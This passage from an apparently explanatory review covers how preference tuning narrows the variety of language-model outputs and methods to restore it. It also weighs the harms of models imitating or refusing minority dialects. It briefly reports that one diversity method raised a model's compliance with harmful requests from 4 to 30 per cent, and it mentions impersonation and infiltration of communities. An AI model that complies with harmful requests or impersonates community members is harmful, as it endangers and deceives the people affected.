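This equals the ordinary optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power β/τ. It resembles a higher temperature applied to whole answers, so an answer that was more likely than another stays more likely. Temperature applied token by token does not guarantee this.

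The table gives the formula's predictions for two cases with β = 0.1. In the first, 20 per cent of judges prefer an answer that started as likely as its only rival. In the second, judges are evenly split, but the answer started with a probability of only 1 per cent.

| Weight on spread (τ) | Answer that 20% of judges prefer | Equally good answer that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 0.0001% | 1% |
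| 0.2 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 29% |
| 1 | 20% | 39% |

At τ = 1, the first answer appears as often as judges prefer it. However, Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high settings and that values between ordinary RLHF and τ = 1 gave the best results. The middle column shows that a modest increase in τ would still leave a minority's answer very rare.

Tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of these measures, and in six it also beat sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens. On hard school mathematics problems, it outperformed ordinary DPO by 10 per cent with 128 attempts per problem, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result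 with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

The stories about doctors also became more varied. Slocum and colleagues print two, one about Alanna and one about Emma Hughes, but both show a doctor beside a seriously ill relative, much like the DPO stories.

This method stops preference tuning from hiding a voice in the first place. It cannot recover what SFT has already removed.

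### Choosing rare answers as the preferred ones

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the DPO loss but change how the preference pairs are chosen. For each prompt, they sample many answers from the model and score them with a reward model. The preferred answer is the most unusual of those scoring near the top of the range, and the rejected answer is the least unusual of those scoring near the bottom. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it low probability, because it contains rare words, or because another model judges it to be different.

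In the first test of Diverse Preference Optimization, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Across 10,000 answers, an average of 24 per cent of these details were distinct. Ordinary DPO, with new answers generated throughout training, reduced this to 8.5 per cent, while Diverse Preference Optimization raised it to 54.1 per cent. The improvement of 45.6 that the paper advertises is the difference in percentage points between the two methods.

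A second headline figure, a 74.6 per cent gain in "story diversity" with a 6.4 per cent drop in quality, was measured on lists of five keywords for a story. This gain is also relative to DPO, and the gain over the starting model was 13.6 per cent. When the starting model wrote full stories from the keywords, stories from the diverse lists used 15 per cent more distinct words than stories from DPO's lists.

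The method may not carry over well to other models and prompts. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) built their own version and found that it did not increase the number of distinct answers from any of three models. They argue that tuning has already removed some good answers from the pool such methods choose from.

Diverse Preference Optimization can help only with hidden range that the reward model already scores highly. If the reward model gives dialect low scores, an answer in dialect never enters the pool of good answers, however unusual it is.

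### Putting the base model's answers back

Samuel and colleagues designed a method, ReDiPO, to widen the pool of answers. For each of about 5,500 open-ended prompts, they took 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its tuned version. The tuned model rewrote the base model's answers in its own style, with instructions to keep the content. After removing unsafe and poor answers, the researchers paired answers with similar quality scores and marked the one less like the rest as preferred. They then trained the tuned model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

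The table shows how many of ten answers to the same prompt were really different, and what share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| | Qwen3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers, base | 8.8 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Distinct answers, tuned | 2.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Distinct answers, after ReDiPO | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Harmful requests met, base | 41% | 55% | 53% |
| Harmful requests met, tuned | 4% | 10% | 23% |
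| Harmful requests met, after ReDiPO | 3% | 8% | 19% |

The method closed 55 to 72 per cent of the diversity gap between the tuned and base models. Samuel and colleagues say it also reduced harmful replies, but the reductions are smaller than the margins of error. It is safer to conclude that the added variety did not make the models noticeably more dangerous. However, Llama's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 74 to 68 per cent.

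The added diversity was in the content of the responses. When asked to invent a monster for a game about a child lost underground, the tuned Qwen model described ten nearly identical child spirits. After ReDiPO, it also described a watcher made of broken glass and a spider with a stone body.

ReDiPO may not restore variety of voice, because it rewrites every recovered answer in the tuned model's style. The instructions asked the model to keep the tone, but a base model's answer in dialect could easily come out in standard prose. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and judged that 70 to 93 per cent kept the original topic at least in part, but nobody checked whether rewrites kept dialect. Samuel and colleagues say that their results do not cover variety of style. ReDiPO can return hidden ideas to a model, and perhaps some degraded ones, if the base model still has them.

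Even successful methods seem to leave some things narrow. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that models trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity still wrote stories with a narrow range of emotional arcs and openings. A preliminary analysis suggests that this training amplifies hidden preferences in the reward signal. A collection of stories could therefore vary in words, names and subjects and still follow the same emotional arc.

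### Setting a target for each point of view

The methods above increase variety in general. *Stance-distribution matching*, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* proposes, lets a developer specify how often each side of a disagreement should appear. Let s be the shares of the model's answers that take each side, and q the shares the developer wants. The objective is

(average reward) − β × KL(π‖π₀) − κ × KL(s‖q)

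At the optimum, each side's share is proportional to

(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(β/(β+κ)) × (its target share)^(κ/(β+κ))

Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one side 99.99 per cent of the answers and the developer wants an even split. If κ equals β, the other side gets about 1 per cent. If κ is nine times β, it gets about 28 per cent. Overcoming a strong collapse therefore requires a large weight on the target.

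One language model decides whether a prompt touches on the disagreement, and another places each answer on a scale between the two sides. The paper reports a preliminary test in two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training pushed the model towards one side of one cultural dimension, as the reward was designed to do, while its answers on a second dimension moved closer to the target.

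Training compares the target with answers pooled from many prompts. A model could therefore meet an even target without varying its answer to the same question, for example by always taking one side on questions about work and the other on questions about family. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling, arguing that users see the mix across many conversations and rarely ask one question repeatedly.

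The penalty also leaves the relative probabilities of answers within each side unchanged. If RLHF has given every argument for a policy the same bland style, arguments against it can return in that style too. The method can bring back hidden opinions, but only those that the developer has listed and the judging model can recognise. It has not been tested for whether it keeps a model steerable. The better evidence that degraded range can be restored is the recovery that followed training on recognition questions in the same paper.

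### Training on a community's own text

A model needs new text to learn a voice it never learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning is a practical way to supply it. A small forum's posts, negligible in a pretraining corpus, can make up the entire fine-tuning dataset. Fine-tuning on such text could also repair a voice that has degraded.

Training a model on human writing does not guarantee that it will write as variedly as people do. Tan and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on half of their mathematics units and essay assignments and tested them on the other half. After SFT on the human texts, the models' outputs were still 78 per cent more alike in wording and 30 per cent more alike in meaning than human texts. DPO, with human texts preferred to the models' own, did no better.

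The models picked up some of the teachers' habits without the judgement behind them. Questions appeared in 27 per cent of the human comments used for training, but in 41.5 per cent of the SFT models' comments. The models repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as teachers did, and relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" Only about three-quarters of their comments were accurate and relevant. In mathematics, 96 per cent of the problems were still calculation or construction problems after training.

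Some results from training small models are more encouraging. In the donation experiment, Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 739 real conversations. It matched GPT-4.1 with Verbalized Sampling on donations, and the complexity of its language was closer to people's. Skobelev and colleagues brought small models close to the human level of variety by training them on survey answers. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to use some dialect with dialect speakers by training it on calibrated preference pairs.

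These successes cover only short survey answers, one kind of conversation and a limited set of dialect features. A community's in-jokes and unstated assumptions are harder to learn, and none of these studies trained a model to write as a member of a subculture and then asked its members to judge the result. Consent is also a more serious question for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because the model is made specifically to imitate the community's writing.

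### Reasons to keep the default narrow

For most requests, people want one good answer, and narrower models are usually better at giving it. In Slocum and colleagues' mathematics tests, the most varied models did worse with only one attempt. Variety can also weaken safeguards. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with an unusual preferred answer. When Samuel and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 4B, the model gave 6.8 distinct answers out of ten, but it complied with 30 per cent of harmful requests, up from 4 per cent. It also became much worse at following instructions.

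ReDiPO added nearly as much variety without a measurable increase in harmful replies, which shows that such an increase is avoidable. Part of the difference may come from ReDiPO's safety filter and its use of answers of similar quality. Chung and colleagues' method was also designed for creative writing and learned from human stories, so a test of refusals doesn't closely match its purpose.

A second defence of narrow output is that a single answer can contain several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that alignment removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and produces longer answers that combine information from several base-model answers. It finds little evidence that useful information disappears. Someone who asks about a disputed policy may be better served by one answer that sets out four positions than by an answer that gives one of them at random.

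This defence works for information but much less well for voice. A balanced summary of what a religious minority thinks doesn't show how its members argue with each other, and a novelist can't use a paragraph about a dialect as dialogue. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, which is otherwise favourable to preference tuning, found that tuned models vary less in vocabulary and sentence structure, which make up much of a voice.

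People have long defended standard languages on similar practical grounds. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, summarise the argument that a common variety helps people understand one another, simplifies administration and widens access to education. They reply that these benefits have never been evenly shared and have often come with stigma for people who speak differently. They add that AI systems do not need everyone to converge on one standard, because a model could translate between varieties or adapt to each user.

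### Harms of imitating minority speech

Even an accurate imitation of a minority language variety can do harm. Smith and colleagues describe three dangers of accurate imitation.

The first is appropriation, since outsiders can use a model to adopt African American English as a style without facing the discrimination that its speakers face. Smith and colleagues give the example of a popular ChatGPT extension that turns text into "Gen Z" slang but often produces African American English, so expressions from Black communities are presented as the slang of a generation. The company that sells the imitation may profit without any benefit to the community.

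Pretending to belong to a group is a more direct threat. Russian misinformation bots have posed as Black people online, and a model that writes a dialect convincingly would make such deception easier. The same ability could help outsiders enter a community's private spaces and watch its members. Bossi and colleagues' undercover agent already attempts this in criminal forums, a use many people would approve of, but a government could use the same technique against a dissident group or a religious minority.

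Inaccurate imitation can cause a different harm by turning a dialect into a caricature. In one study that Smith and colleagues cite, ChatGPT imitated the variety of English that people used when writing to it. Native speakers of minority varieties rated these imitations as demeaning more often than replies to standard English. Better training might reduce caricature, but it would make deception easier.

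### Harms of refusing

A model that writes only standard English avoids these dangers, but it gives worse service to people who want to write and get replies in their own variety, such as Singlish. Smith and colleagues call this a form of erasure. People may also learn to write in a standard variety to get better answers. Similar pressure to switch causes psychological harm in other settings, although nobody has yet shown this with chatbots. Because people tend to trust automated systems too much, a model that always uses one variety may also strengthen the belief that the others are incorrect.

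Keeping dialect out of a model's output doesn't protect dialect speakers from being misunderstood or talked down to. Smith and colleagues cite a study that compared models' replies to eight non-standard varieties of English with their replies to standard American and British English. The replies to the non-standard varieties left out at least 84 per cent of those varieties' distinctive features. Native speakers rated these replies as worse than the replies to standard English on comprehension (by 10 per cent), stereotyping (16 per cent), condescension (12 per cent) and demeaning content (22 per cent).

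To address these harms, models need to understand minority varieties better, which is a separate ability from writing in them. A developer could train a model to understand Nigerian Pidgin or the slang of a forum while keeping its replies in standard English. This would help users and moderators, and would add less risk of impersonation than training the model to write in those varieties. But it would not help the novelist or the person who wants a reply in Singlish.

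### What speakers say they want

Evidence about which dialect speakers want chatbots to use is limited. In the clearest finding that Smith and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used "mainstream" or "standard" English to chatbots that used African American English. On its face, this supports the narrow default and counts against assuming that every user wants answers in their own dialect.

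The preference has several possible explanations, which point to different policies. The imitations may have been poor, since Smith and colleagues also cite evidence that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had trouble producing natural African American English. In that case, speakers might welcome better ones. Or they may object to the imitation itself, however good it is, because people often switch into a shared variety to show that they belong to the same group, and a chatbot does not belong to it. Speakers may also have learned to expect standard language from anything official. Developers should be careful with this last explanation, because they could use it as an excuse to ignore what people say they want.

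The finding also concerns only the language a chatbot uses with speakers of one dialect. It does not show whether those speakers want the model to understand their dialect, write it for a character in a play, or help them draft a message to a friend. Other groups, such as Singlish speakers or the members of a small online community, may feel differently.

A model could use a standard variety by default and another when the user asks for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* argues more generally that a narrow default can be a useful fallback, provided the model adapts once it learns what the user needs. This arrangement fits the reported preference for standard English and still serves users who want dialect. It doesn't prevent impersonation, because an impostor can make the same request as a genuine speaker.

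Developers can instead limit the imitation of hostile communities to specialised models with separate access. A moderation team that needs realistic abuse to test its filters can use such a model, as several of the simulation studies did, so the public assistant doesn't have to write it. This suits extremist forums better than dialects, because dialect speakers are ordinary users of the public assistant.

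Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct for every model and context. They are more concerned about who decides, because a few companies now make these choices and the affected communities rarely have a say. They recommend giving those communities more control over how models use their language, and want developers to test for discrimination by language variety as they already test for toxicity. Such tests would at least show how a model treats people who write to it in dialect, whichever variety it replies in.
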